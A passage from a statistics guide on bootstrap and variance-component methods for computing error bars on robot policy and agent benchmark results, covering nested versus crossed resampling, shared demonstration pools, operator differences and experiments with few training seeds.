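```
FLAT
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw n*m scores from all n*m scores
    record their average

RUN-LEVEL
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw n policies
    keep every score of each drawn policy
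    record the average

NESTED
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw n policies
    for each drawn policy:
        draw m of that policy's own episodes
    record the average

CROSSED
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw n policies
    draw m start states, once for all policies
    for each drawn policy and each drawn start state:
        keep the score where the two meet
    record the average

All draws are with replacement.
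Interval: the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the averages.
```

Suppose three policies each attempt the task from four positions, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Policy B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Policy C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The overall average is 50%. Here is one possible draw under each scheme. The last three schemes draw the same policies to make comparison easier.

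| Bootstrap | What the draw picks | Scores kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Any 12 scores from the table | 5 successes, 7 failures | 42% |
| Run-level | Policies A, A, C | A: 1, 1, 1, 0; A: 1, 1, 1, 0; C: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 58% |
| Nested | Policies A, A, C; positions 1, 2, 2, 4 for the first A, 3, 4, 4, 1 for the second A, and 1, 3, 3, 4 for C | A: 1, 1, 1, 0; A: 1, 0, 0, 1; C: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 50% |
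| Crossed | Policies A, A, C; positions 1, 1, 2, 3 for all of them | A: 1, 1, 1, 1; A: 1, 1, 1, 1; C: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 83% |

The crossed draw left out the hard position 4 for every policy, so all three scores rose together. In the nested draw, position 4 was drawn once for the first copy of A, twice for the second and once for C. When each policy gets its own draw of positions, easy and hard draws partly cancel out across policies.

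If the laboratory tested each policy several times from each position, the crossed draw keeps all those repeats. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives the rule for people responding to words. If a person is drawn twice and a word three times, each of that person's responses to that word appears in the resample six times, so five responses become 30.

### Copying the experiment

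The resampling should repeat whatever the laboratory would do differently if it ran the experiment again.

| How the laboratory tested | What the claim covers | What to resample |
|---|---|---|
| One policy from random start states | This policy, new start states | Episodes |
| Each policy from its own start states | New training runs, new start states | Runs, then episodes within each run (nested) |
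| All policies from one panel | New training runs, new start states | Runs and start states separately (crossed) |
| All policies from one panel | New training runs, this panel | Runs only |

If several training seeds share a demonstration set, nested resampling needs to draw demonstration sets first, then training runs within each set, then episodes.

A wrong choice can matter a great deal. Take the earlier example of a method that succeeds 60% of the time, and suppose that fifty policies, each trained on its own demonstration set, all run from one panel of 100 positions. On average, the four bootstraps would give the following standard errors:

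| Bootstrap | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Flat | 0.7 points |
| Run-level | 1.5 points |
| Nested | 1.7 points |
| Crossed | 2.8 points |

As calculated earlier, the correct values are 1.5 points for this panel and 2.7 for new positions. The run-level bootstrap therefore suits claims about this panel, and the crossed bootstrap suits claims about new positions. The nested bootstrap suits neither because it draws positions separately for each policy, which divides the panel's contribution by fifty, as if the laboratory had collected 5,000 different positions.

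*GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this mistake. It compares two ways for a language model to organise its skills, testing both on the same tasks in each of three runs. The paper notes that treating episodes as independent would understate the variance because the same tasks recur in every run. But its bootstrap draws three runs and then draws tasks separately within each one, which is the nested scheme.

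On one set of unfamiliar household tasks, their method scored 3.3 points higher, with an interval from 0.8 to 5.8. If all the variation came from the method's advantage differing between tasks, a correct interval for new tasks would be about √3 times as wide and would include zero. If the variation came mostly from differences between runs, the interval would hardly change. We can't tell from the published interval which is the case.

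### How well nested intervals cover

Anglin simulated nested data in which a text classifier was right 90% of the time on average, and its accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The people correspond to policies and their texts to episodes. With about 30 texts per person, an interval that treated all texts as independent contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time.

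With 20 people, the run-level bootstrap reached 91.7% coverage and the nested bootstrap 94.7%. Both added an imaginary person with one correct and one incorrect text to prevent zero-width intervals. But with about three texts per person and the same adjustment, the run-level bootstrap's coverage stayed close to 95%, while the nested bootstrap's coverage was consistently above 95% and its intervals were wider than necessary.

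The difference follows from the earlier variance formula for policies with their own start states. On average, the run-level bootstrap gives (n − 1)/n of the correct variance, slightly too little. It already includes the noise from episodes, because that noise affects each policy's average. The nested bootstrap resamples the episodes too, so it counts the formula's last term, (σ²_S + σ²_R)/nm, almost twice. With 20 people, the nested standard error is about 20% too large when each contributes three texts, but only 7% too large when each contributes 30.

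With few policies, the two errors can cancel. In the 60% example with five policies and 100 episodes each, the correct standard error is 5.0 points. The run-level bootstrap gives 4.4 on average, and the nested one gives 4.9. The nested version is closer here by luck, and the errors won't necessarily cancel in other designs.

For success rates, Anglin prefers a formula where possible. The formula replaces the number of episodes with the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative, and reduces that number further when there are few policies. In the same example, the 500 episodes count as 98, as calculated earlier. Multiplying by (1.96/2.776)² to allow for having only five policies reduces this to about 49. The Wilson interval for a 60% success rate in 49 episodes is 46% to 73%.

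D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested deeper nesting. Their benchmark measures how well AI agents operate phone apps. Each app has several scenarios, such as sending money, and each scenario has several configurations with different data, colours and starting screens. The agent attempts each configuration several times.

They set up a simulation with 15 apps, 8 scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and 3 attempts at each. They took the amount of variation from real tests, in which success rates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points between an app's scenarios and about 5 between a scenario's configurations. Over 200 simulated experiments, the 95% intervals had the following coverage:

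| What the bootstrap resampled | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Each simulated experiment contained 9,720 attempts, so chance within attempts could add at most half a point to the standard error. The choice of scenarios added about 2.3 points (25/√120), and the first two bootstraps leave out this source of error.

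Resampling every level can also make intervals wider than necessary. In another simulation, where scenarios and configurations within an app did not differ, the full bootstrap's intervals had an average width of 6.1 points. Not resampling configurations cut the width to 2.4 points, and both sets of intervals contained the true score every time. The 95% coverage in the main simulation therefore depends on how much the scenarios differed.

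Their procedure also combines nested and crossed resampling in one bootstrap. Scenarios are nested within apps, so the bootstrap draws them separately for each app. Within a scenario, every colour scheme can occur with every starting screen, so the bootstrap draws these two factors independently.

### A study that resampled both

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, used crossed resampling in an imitation-learning study large enough to give informative results. They asked how many demonstrations from inexperienced operators are needed to replace those from experienced ones, using data from robomimic, a public collection of human demonstrations on simulated robot tasks. In the main task, Square, the robot places a square nut on a rod. Two operators labelled "Better" and two labelled "Worse" each recorded 50 demonstrations.

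Guo and colleagues trained policies on sets of eight sizes, from 12 to 100 demonstrations, with the Worse operators contributing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each set. They used 24 seeds for the pure sets and the half-and-half set, and 12 of those seeds for the other two mixtures, for a total of 768 policies. A seed fixed both the order in which demonstrations entered the sets and the randomness of training, and each seed's larger sets contained its smaller ones. Differences between seeds therefore reflect both the choice of demonstrations and the randomness of training. They don't fully capture the variation to expect from newly recorded demonstrations, because every seed drew from the same pool.

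Every policy ran from the same 100 start states. Each episode lasted up to 200 seconds, and the researchers recorded when the robot first succeeded, so they could apply several time limits to the same episodes.

For each seed, they plotted the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations N. They fitted parallel lines, one for each mixture of operators. The horizontal distance between two lines gives k, how many times as many demonstrations one mixture needs to match the other's success rate. For the all-Worse sets at robomimic's limit of 25 seconds, k averaged 1.55, so 62 Worse demonstrations gave the same success rate as 40 Better ones.

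If demonstrations kept their separate values when mixed, a half-and-half set would have a multiple k_add given by

$$\frac{1}{k_{\text{add}}} = 0.5 + \frac{0.5}{k}.$$

For k = 1.55, the predicted multiple, k_add, is 1.22. The log excess is the logarithm of the ratio of the mixed set's actual multiple to k_add. In one seed, k was 2.07, k_add was 1.35 and the actual multiple was 1.68, so the log excess was 0.22. The average log excess over all seeds was 0.13, so a mixed set needed about 13% more demonstrations than predicted.

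A bootstrap of these results has to draw whole seeds, because the policies from each seed (up to 40) share demonstrations. Only half of the seeds covered all five mixtures, so Guo and colleagues drew separately from the seeds with five mixtures and those with three. They also drew 100 start states from the panel and applied the same draw to every policy. The table below gives the intervals from 20,000 draws. Each is a 98.3% interval instead of a 95% one, to keep the overall error rate for the three effects within 5%.

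| Effect on the log scale | Estimate | Resampling seeds | Resampling start states | Resampling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log excess of the half-and-half set at 25 seconds | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Change in the all-Worse multiple from 25 to 100 seconds | −0.33 | −0.39 to −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.29 | −0.42 to −0.26 |
| Change in the log excess from 25 to 100 seconds | 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

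Mixing operators therefore increases cost for new start states as well as new seeds, though the increase could be as low as 3% or as high as 26%. Even with a panel of 100, start states contributed almost as much uncertainty as seeds did.

Another of their results holds for this panel of start states but may not for new ones. With a limit of 100 seconds, the all-Worse multiple was 1.11. Its 95% interval over seeds runs from 1.02 to 1.22, so the Worse demonstrations were still less valuable on these start states. Resampling the start states as well widened the interval to 0.97 to 1.27, which includes 1, or no difference.

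Success rose less steeply with more demonstrations when a set included Worse operators, with a slope 0.14 lower on the log-odds scale. The 95% intervals for this difference in slope are even harder to interpret.

| What the bootstrap resampled | 95% interval for the slope difference |
|---|---|
| Seeds | −0.23 to −0.05 |
| Blocks | −0.22 to −0.04 |
| Seeds and blocks | −0.27 to 0.01 |

A reader would conclude from either of the first two intervals that the slopes differ, but the third doesn't settle whether they do. For this analysis, Guo and colleagues tested five versions of each network saved late in training (checkpoints). Each block combines one checkpoint with its start states, so the results can't show whether the added uncertainty comes from the start states or from changes in the network between checkpoints.

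### Why the crossed bootstrap tends to be too wide

In 2000 Peter McCullagh proved that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data. He also showed, as *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) explains, that drawing rows and columns independently with replacement slightly overestimates the variance when the table is complete and the effects have constant variances. Art Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), which gave this procedure its name, showed that the variance estimate usually remains only slightly too large even when many cells are empty and the variances differ.

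The overestimate comes from the remainder, the part of each score that belongs to one policy in one episode. With many policies and start states, the crossed bootstrap's variance averages approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2+\sigma_U^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{m} + \frac{3\sigma_R^2}{nm}.$$

The correct formula has 1 in place of 3. The bootstrap counts the variance of the remainders three times: once from drawing policies, once from drawing start states, and once from the combination of the two draws.

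In the example with fifty policies, the remainder is a small part of the total, so the standard error is 2.8 points instead of 2.7. In the worst case, where policies and start states have no effects of their own and all variation is remainder, the interval would be √3 (about 1.7) times as wide as it should be. The excess width is usually much smaller in real panels, because some start states are harder than others for nearly every policy.

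*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is nevertheless valid in the limit of many rows and columns, for averages and for other quantities that change smoothly with the data. This is compatible with McCullagh's result because the remainder term, which the bootstrap counts three times, shrinks with n times m, while the other terms shrink only with n or with m. As long as policies or start states have some effect of their own, the triple counting eventually becomes negligible.

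Resampling runs and start states separately allows a rough correction. The variance from resampling only the runs includes the run term and the remainder once each, and the variance from resampling only the start states includes the start-state term and the remainder once each. Twice the sum of these two variances, minus the crossed variance, includes each of the three terms once. This is consistent with McCullagh's result because the corrected variance combines three bootstraps rather than using a single resampling scheme.

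For the log excess measured by Guo and colleagues, the half-widths are 0.07 for seeds, 0.055 for start states and 0.10 for both together. The calculation gives √(2(0.07² + 0.055²) − 0.10²), or about 0.08, so the interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.21. The result is approximate because it uses rounded interval ends and assumes the draws are roughly bell-shaped.

The same correction would reduce the half-width for the slope difference from 0.14 to about 0.11, and the interval would then exclude zero. However, resampling only five blocks has the opposite bias, making an interval too narrow. The result is too borderline to establish a difference in slope.

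### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the variance components directly instead of redrawing the data. For success-or-failure scores from a shared panel, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}} = \mu + a_i + s_k,$$

where p_ik is the probability that policy i succeeds from start state k. The model assumes that the policy effects a_i and the start-state effects s_k follow bell curves, and it estimates the variance of each along with the overall level μ. A comparison of two methods adds a term for the method.

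Such a model avoids the triple counting, handles missing episodes, and shows how much of the uncertainty comes from policies and how much from start states. Owen called bootstrapping from a fitted model of this kind "more principled" than the pigeonhole version, but noted that such models are hard to fit when the data are severely unbalanced. This is less of a problem for a robot benchmark in which every policy runs from every start state.

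But the interval's reliability depends on which effects the model includes. Guo and colleagues also fitted a mixed model to the slope difference, with an effect for each block and a separate level and slope for each seed. Its interval ran from −0.18 to −0.11, less than half as wide as the one from resampling seeds alone. They note that this interval treats the blocks as fixed and that the success counts varied about 1.6 times as much as the model predicted.

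Correcting for that extra variation would widen the interval by only about a quarter, so the model must also be missing something else. It apparently has no separate effect for each trained policy. If so, it treats a policy's 500 episodes as independent after accounting for the seed and the block, much as a flat bootstrap would. Resampling whole seeds avoids this problem by keeping each policy's episodes together, so the researcher doesn't have to list every reason they might be similar.

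Such a model averages log-odds, so its average also differs from the average success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time from half of the start states and 25% of the time from the others. Its average success rate is 60%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 72%. Estimating the average success rate requires averaging the model's predicted probabilities over start states and policies.

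### Tasks, and a case with only three seeds

The earlier distinction between random and fixed effects also applies to benchmarks with several tasks. A bootstrap should resample tasks that stand for a larger collection, such as puzzles from a generator, and hold the others fixed. D'Oro and colleagues hold their 15 apps fixed because they chose them deliberately, and they resample the scenarios within each app. Their intervals therefore cover new scenarios in those apps but not other apps. Holding the apps fixed also lets each one count equally, however many scenarios it has.

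The software that Agarwal and colleagues published for reinforcement-learning results offers both choices. By default it keeps the tasks fixed and draws training runs separately for each one, which matches their Atari experiment, where every agent learned a single game. When one robot policy performs all the tasks, the bootstrap should instead draw each policy together with its scores on every task, because a lucky training run may do well on many tasks at once.

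May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, resampled both seeds and tasks. They trained language-model agents to solve puzzles by writing Python code. Some agents trained in a system that kept their variables between turns, others in one that erased them, and each kind was tested in both systems. The researchers asked whether a mismatch between training and testing does more harm when the agent can make fewer tool calls per turn.

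May and colleagues ran three training seeds on the same eight puzzles, so their data were crossed, not nested. They therefore resampled seeds and puzzles independently, 5,000 times. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, the lower limit on calls increased the loss in score from the mismatch by 0.45, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71.

Although this interval excludes zero, they chose not to rely on it. With three seeds, one draw in nine consists of the same seed three times, so the bootstrap provides very little information about how seeds vary. They gave more weight to the effect being positive for each seed separately (0.37, 0.47 and 0.51). That is weak evidence by itself, because three effects with random signs would all have the same sign one time in four. A larger test on 25 puzzles, with one of the seeds, gave an effect of 0.31 and an interval from 0.04 to 0.57, but that interval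 accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of puzzles.

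## What changes when all demonstration sets come from one pool?

The calculations so far assumed that the laboratory records every demonstration set separately. In practice, researchers usually record one large collection, the pool, and draw smaller sets from it. Two sets from the same pool often share some recordings, so policies trained on them tend to do well or badly together.

In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had novices steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Six novices who saw the hand's real shape on their screens produced 320 successful demonstrations. Five training runs started from the same initial weights, each using a random 100 of these demonstrations. The spread of the five scores therefore measures how much the score depends on which 100 of the 320 are used, but not how much it would change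 if six other novices had recorded another 320.

### How much two subsets share

Suppose that each demonstration i raises or lowers a policy's score by its own amount e_i, independently of the others, with mean zero and variance τ². A policy trained on a set S of N demonstrations then has an average score of

$$\mu + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S} e_i,$$

and the set variance is σ²_D = τ²/N.

Now draw two random subsets of size N from a pool of P. Each demonstration in one subset has a probability of N/P of also being in the other, so the subsets share N²/P demonstrations on average. For subsets of 50 from a pool of 200, that is 12.5. Each shared demonstration adds τ²/N² to the covariance of the two scores, which gives

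$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{N^2}{P}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{N^2} = \frac{\tau^2}{P}, \qquad \mathrm{Corr} = \frac{\tau^2/P}{\tau^2/N} = \frac{N}{P}.$$

The variance observed between subsets leaves out what they have in common, so on average it is only σ²_D(1 − N/P). The average over K subsets has a variance of

$$\sigma_D^2\left[\frac{N}{P} + \frac{1-N/P}{K}\right].$$

The term N/P comes from the luck of the pool, and training on more subsets doesn't reduce it.

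For five subsets of 50 from a pool of 200, with the earlier set variance of 0.0064, the set effects contribute the following:

| | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Five random subsets, estimated from their spread | 0.0064 × 0.75/5 = 0.00096 | 3.1 points |
| Five random subsets, true value for a new pool | 0.0064 × (0.25 + 0.75/5) = 0.00256 | 5.1 points |
| Five separately recorded sets | 0.0064/5 = 0.00128 | 3.6 points |

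With 20 subsets, the standard error calculated from their spread would be 1.5 points, but the true standard error would be 4.3. Drawing more subsets from this pool can't reduce it below 4.0.

Seeds and test episodes add the same amount to the estimated variance as to the true variance, so the relative error is smaller. With the earlier seed variance of 0.0036 and 100 episodes per policy, the standard error estimated from the spread of the scores is 4.6 points, while the true standard error is 6.1. A 95% t interval from the five scores would then contain the method score in about 90% of experiments.

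The error grows as the subsets approach the size of the pool. In the additive model, a set variance of 0.0064 for 50 demonstrations implies the following standard deviations for other sizes:

| Demonstrations per set | Between newly recorded sets | Between random subsets of a pool of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3 points | 10.6 points |
| 50 | 8.0 points | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 5.7 points | 4.0 points |
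| 200 | 4.0 points | 0 |

At 200 demonstrations, every subset is the whole pool, so scores can differ only because of training randomness and testing. The same happens in the largest single-group sets of Guo and colleagues, which contain every demonstration from the group. On a graph of success against the number of demonstrations, error bars over subsets therefore narrow too quickly as the number grows, even though a newly recorded pool would still give a different result.

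### When demonstrations don't add up

In the additive model, a demonstration contributes the same amount whatever else is in the set. This is often wrong for a neural policy. A recording with the object near the left edge of the table may help a lot if no other recording covers that area, but very little if ten others do.

Demonstrations can also conflict when combined in one set, even if each one completes the task. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, scripted successful demonstrations of a simulated grasp. When the 30 demonstrations in a set had similar paths, grips and timing, the resulting policies succeeded in 87.5% of episodes. When only the timing varied between demonstrations, the policies succeeded in 2.5%.

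Guo and colleagues found a smaller conflict in human recordings. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second time limit, policies trained only on the Worse operators succeeded in 52% of episodes. Policies trained on an equal mixture of Better and Worse operators succeeded in 47%, even though the Better demonstrations were slightly more useful on their own. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) reports that success on simulated tasks sometimes fell as the number of demonstrations grew, and suggests that more varied trajectories don't necessarily help learning. Chance differences between training runs could explain some of these drops.

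Interactions like these make overlap less of a problem. If a set's score depended entirely on how well pairs of demonstrations fit together, two subsets of 50 from a pool of 200 would share a quarter of their demonstrations but only about 6% of their pairs. Their scores would have a correlation of 0.06 instead of 0.25. The standard error estimated from the spread of five subsets would be 3.5 points, compared with a true value of 4.0. As long as the demonstrations are independent, N/P is the highest correlation that random overlap can produce.

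Demonstrations from one pool are often not independent, which makes the problem worse. The pause at the start of Cowling's recordings was a habit of the only operator, so it affected every subset, and comparing subsets could not have revealed the damage it did. Cowling also recorded the demonstrations in nine batches of 25, each in slightly different light. If light affects training, sets made of whole batches will differ more than sets that mix all nine, and will give a better idea of what another recording session would produce.

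### The same problem in cross-validation

Researchers who train classifiers often have a single data set too. They split it at random into n₁ training examples and n₂ test examples, repeat this J times, and average the J test results. The results are correlated because the splits reuse the same examples. Nadeau and Bengio (2003) worked out how to correct for this correlation in *Inference for the Generalization Error*.

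If J scores all have the same correlation ρ with each other and their sample variance is S², an unbiased estimate of the variance of their mean is

$$\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)S^2.$$

The usual t test includes only the 1/J. Since ρ is hard to estimate, Nadeau and Bengio made a simplifying assumption: the error on a test example depends on that example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. The correlation then comes only from shared test examples and equals n₂/(n₁ + n₂), so the formula becomes

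$$\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)S^2.$$

With 15 splits that each hold back a tenth of the data, the bracket grows from 1/15 to 1/15 + 1/9, making the standard error 1.6 times as large. Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction on 500 samples of 300 examples from a letter-recognition data set, using tests meant to reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected it far more often, while the corrected test came close to 10%.

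The correction can't be exact in general. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of that variance for every distribution of data, so any correction has to assume something about the correlation.

The ratio n₂/n₁ doesn't apply to a robot tested from new start positions, because there the correlation comes from shared training data, which Nadeau and Bengio's assumption ignores. Under the additive model, ρ is N/P and the corrected variance is

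$$\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{N}{P-N}\right)s_D^2,$$

where s²_D is the observed variance between subsets due to the demonstrations alone. In the example, (1/5 + 50/150) × 0.0048 = 0.00256, which gives the correct 5.1 points.

Estimating s²_D separately requires at least two seeds per subset. Applying the formula to the whole variance of the five success rates would also inflate the part due to seeds and episodes, giving 7.6 points instead of the correct 6.1. For five subsets of 100 from Yamaguchi and colleagues' pool of 320, the correction would make the standard error up to 1.8 times as large, even if all 320 demonstrations were independent.

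Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a more cautious method that doesn't require assuming a value for ρ. The researcher splits the data in half, runs the whole procedure on each half, and takes half the squared difference between the two results as an estimate of the variance. Averaging over several splits makes the estimate steadier. For the arm, the researcher would split the 200 demonstrations into two pools of 100. The estimate is too high for the full pool because results from smaller pools vary more (6.2 points instead of 5.1 in the example). Each split also requires training ten more policies.

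### Which sources of chance to vary

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied this kind of correlation in five tasks involving images, text and molecules. Anything that all training runs share makes their scores correlated, and extra runs then help less. For k runs with variance v and correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

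$$\frac{v}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\rho v.$$

They compared cheap designs with an ideal one that redraws everything for each run and repeats the search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The table shows how many ideal runs would be as precise as a long series of cheap ones:

| What varied between runs | Equivalent number of ideal runs |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 2 at best |
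| Data split | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except the hyperparameter search | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

One hundred low-compute runs took 21 hours, while 100 ideal runs took 1,070 hours. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible.

For the robot arm, this means giving each training run its own subset as well as its own seed. Five seeds on one set of 50 demonstrations give a standard error of 8.7 points for the method score, as calculated earlier. Five random subsets from the pool, each with a new seed, reduce it to 6.1 points for the same amount of training. But like any design that trains once per set, this one can't separate the effect of the set from the effect of the seed.

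Bouthillier and colleagues also found that redrawing the data caused more variation than any other source. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. But each redraw changed the test set as well as the training set, so this doesn't show that training data matters more than the seed. In the three classification tasks, the limited size of the test set was enough to explain most of the variation.

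### Drawing demonstrations with replacement

Bouthillier and colleagues used a bootstrap to redraw the data. They sampled a new training set with replacement and trained again for each draw, whereas the bootstraps in the previous section resampled the scores of finished policies.

In P draws from a pool of P, the probability of never drawing a particular demonstration is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{P}\right)^P \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%.$$

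A bootstrap set contains about 63% of the distinct demonstrations in the pool. With a pool of 200, the policy trains on about 127 different demonstrations, some of them more than once.

Under the additive model, the spread between bootstrap sets is about right. For a pool of 200, the estimated standard deviation is 4.0 points, whereas random subsets of 200 would show no variation. But the scores will be too low if the policy still benefits from more data. Cowling's ACT policies succeeded in 45% of episodes after 50 demonstrations and 92% after 100. A bootstrap set drawn from those 100 would have about 63 distinct demonstrations, so it would probably score well below 92%.

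The spread can also be too large on such a steep part of the curve, where results are more sensitive to the choice of demonstrations. Copies of one demonstration can end up in both the training data and the data held back for choosing a checkpoint. Setting aside the held-back demonstrations before drawing prevents this.

### Four ways to obtain demonstration sets

The table compares the main designs for sets of 50 demonstrations. The standard errors are for the method score and include only the uncertainty that comes from the demonstrations.

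| Design | Demonstrations to record | Standard error | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five newly recorded sets | 250 | 3.6 points | New recordings made in the same way |
| Four disjoint subsets | 200 | 4.0 points | The same, if the recordings in the pool are independent |
| Five random subsets | 200 | 5.1 points | This pool, or new pools after a correction |
| One nested series of 25, 50, 100 and 200 | 200 | 8.0 points at 50 | How success changes as this particular collection grows |

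Disjoint subsets share no demonstrations, so the ordinary formula for independent sets applies to them. Four disjoint subsets also give a more precise average than five random ones, with one fewer training run, because they use every demonstration exactly once. However, a pool of P demonstrations provides at most P/N disjoint subsets of size N. A pool of 200 provides only two subsets of 100, and two subsets give a very poor estimate of the spread.

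Nested subsets are best for comparing set sizes. Suppose that 50 and 100 demonstrations would on average give equally good policies. If the two sets were recorded separately, chance differences between the recordings would produce a gap in scores with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. If the larger set contains the smaller one, the standard deviation falls to 5.7 because the sets share some demonstrations. But a single nested series, like Cowling's, has only one set of each size, so it can't show how much the results would differ with another series. Drawing a new series for each seed gives a rough estimate of that variation, but only for series drawn from the same pool.

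Recording new demonstration sets supports the broadest claim, and it can take much less time than training, as it did for Cowling. Even with new sets, too few test episodes can hide differences between them. Sun and colleagues generated four separate sets for each condition in their simulation and trained on each with the same seed. The success rates for consistent grasping had a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points, but testing each policy for ten episodes would produce about 10.5 points by chance alone, so the experiment can't show whether the choice of set affected success.

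### Fifty demonstrations from one person

Fifty demonstrations from one person show how much that person's work varies, but not how much people differ from one another. If the claim is about operators in general, the statistical model needs another variance component, σ²_H, for differences between people. When M people contribute equally, this component adds σ²_H/M to the variance of the average, however many demonstrations each person records.

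Sun and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a policy's success can depend heavily on who provides the demonstrations. Twenty people with no knowledge of robotics practised lifting a prism. All wore the same kind of headset, but only ten saw guidance in it, which showed a consistent path, grip and speed. Each person then recorded 30 demonstrations without guidance, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's recordings. Every demonstration completed the task, but the policies succeeded in an average of 75% of real episodes when the demonstrator had practised with guidance and 15% otherwise. If half of a laboratory's operators had such training, these averages would imply a standard deviation between operators of about 30 percentage points in success rate.

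Within each group, the evidence for differences between people is weaker. Success rates had standard deviations of 10.8 and 5.3 points, both smaller than chance alone would produce with ten independent episodes per policy. On a later task with an obstacle, success rates for the policies of the ten people without guided training had a standard deviation of 13.4 points over 20 episodes each, compared with 9.6 expected by chance. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 9 points for differences between people and between their recordings, but the excess over chance is only just significant.

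Guo and colleagues compared six operators more precisely, with 40 demonstrations from each, three seeds and 500 episodes per policy. Depending on the operator, equal success required between 0.92 and 2.53 times as many demonstrations as the average for the two Better operators. At 40 demonstrations, these multiples correspond to success rates of roughly 33% and 9%. The two operators labelled Worse differed greatly (1.41 and 2.53), and the first did better than one labelled Okay (1.58). The six success rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, but the operators were chosen to represent three levels of experience, so the rates don't estimate σ²_H for any wider population.

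In *I3L* (2026), a person takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the policy learns from the corrections. At first, three operators controlled the robot 16%, 35% and 16% of the time. Some of that difference may reflect how readily each person intervened rather than how well their policies worked.

To see how this affects an error bar, suppose the standard deviation is 8 points between people and also 8 points between sets of 50 demonstrations from the same person.

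| Who records the five sets | Standard error suggested by the spread | True standard error for new people |
|---|---|---|
| One person records all of them | 3.6 points | 8.8 points |
| Five people each record ten demonstrations for every set | 3.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Five people each record one whole set | 5.1 points | 5.1 points |

If the same five people contribute to every set, the average is more precise, but the spread between sets leaves out most of the differences between people. The spread includes those differences if each person records a whole set. The two designs also estimate different quantities, because mixing people can change how well a policy learns. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, policies trained on 40 demonstrations from a single Better operator outperformed policies trained on 40 from both Better operators by 0.60 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a success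 rate from 20% to about 31%.

Comparisons of recording equipment are especially prone to this problem. *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026) compares two ways of steering a robot by having one expert record 50 demonstrations with each. Over three training seeds and 250 start states, policies trained on one interface's demonstrations succeeded about three times as often as those trained on the other's. Using the same expert means that the result can't be due to one interface having a more skilled operator. But another expert might find the other interface easier, and neither more seeds nor more start states would show this. Yamaguchi and colleagues also had only one group of novices for each way of displaying the robot hand. Among the six novices who saw the hand's real shape, success rates while recording had a standard deviation of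 26 points, about five times what chance would produce, so the researchers ran no significance test between the displays.

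## What can be concluded from three, five or ten training runs?

Estimating an interval for a training method requires several training runs, but most studies have only a few because each run takes a lot of compute. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Every deep reinforcement-learning paper they reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

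Five training runs per program can suggest a difference where none exists. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two copies of the same implementation of an algorithm called DDPG on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, with five seeds each. Welch's t test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gave a p-value of 0.031, and a bootstrap interval put the first copy's lead between 259 and 1,564 points of return.

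When two algorithms perform equally well, a test at the 5% level should still find a difference in one comparison out of 20. To measure the actual rate, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a difference about 10% of the time, and Welch's test somewhat more than 5%.

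Agarwal and colleagues found that five or fewer runs had been usual since researchers began training deep networks on Atari games. One reason is the computation required, since five runs on each of more than 50 games took over 1,000 days of graphics-processor time. The Atari 100k benchmark requires less computation and gives an agent only two to three hours of play per game, but most papers that used it still reported three or five runs.

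### Intervals from a handful of runs

For n runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the t interval is

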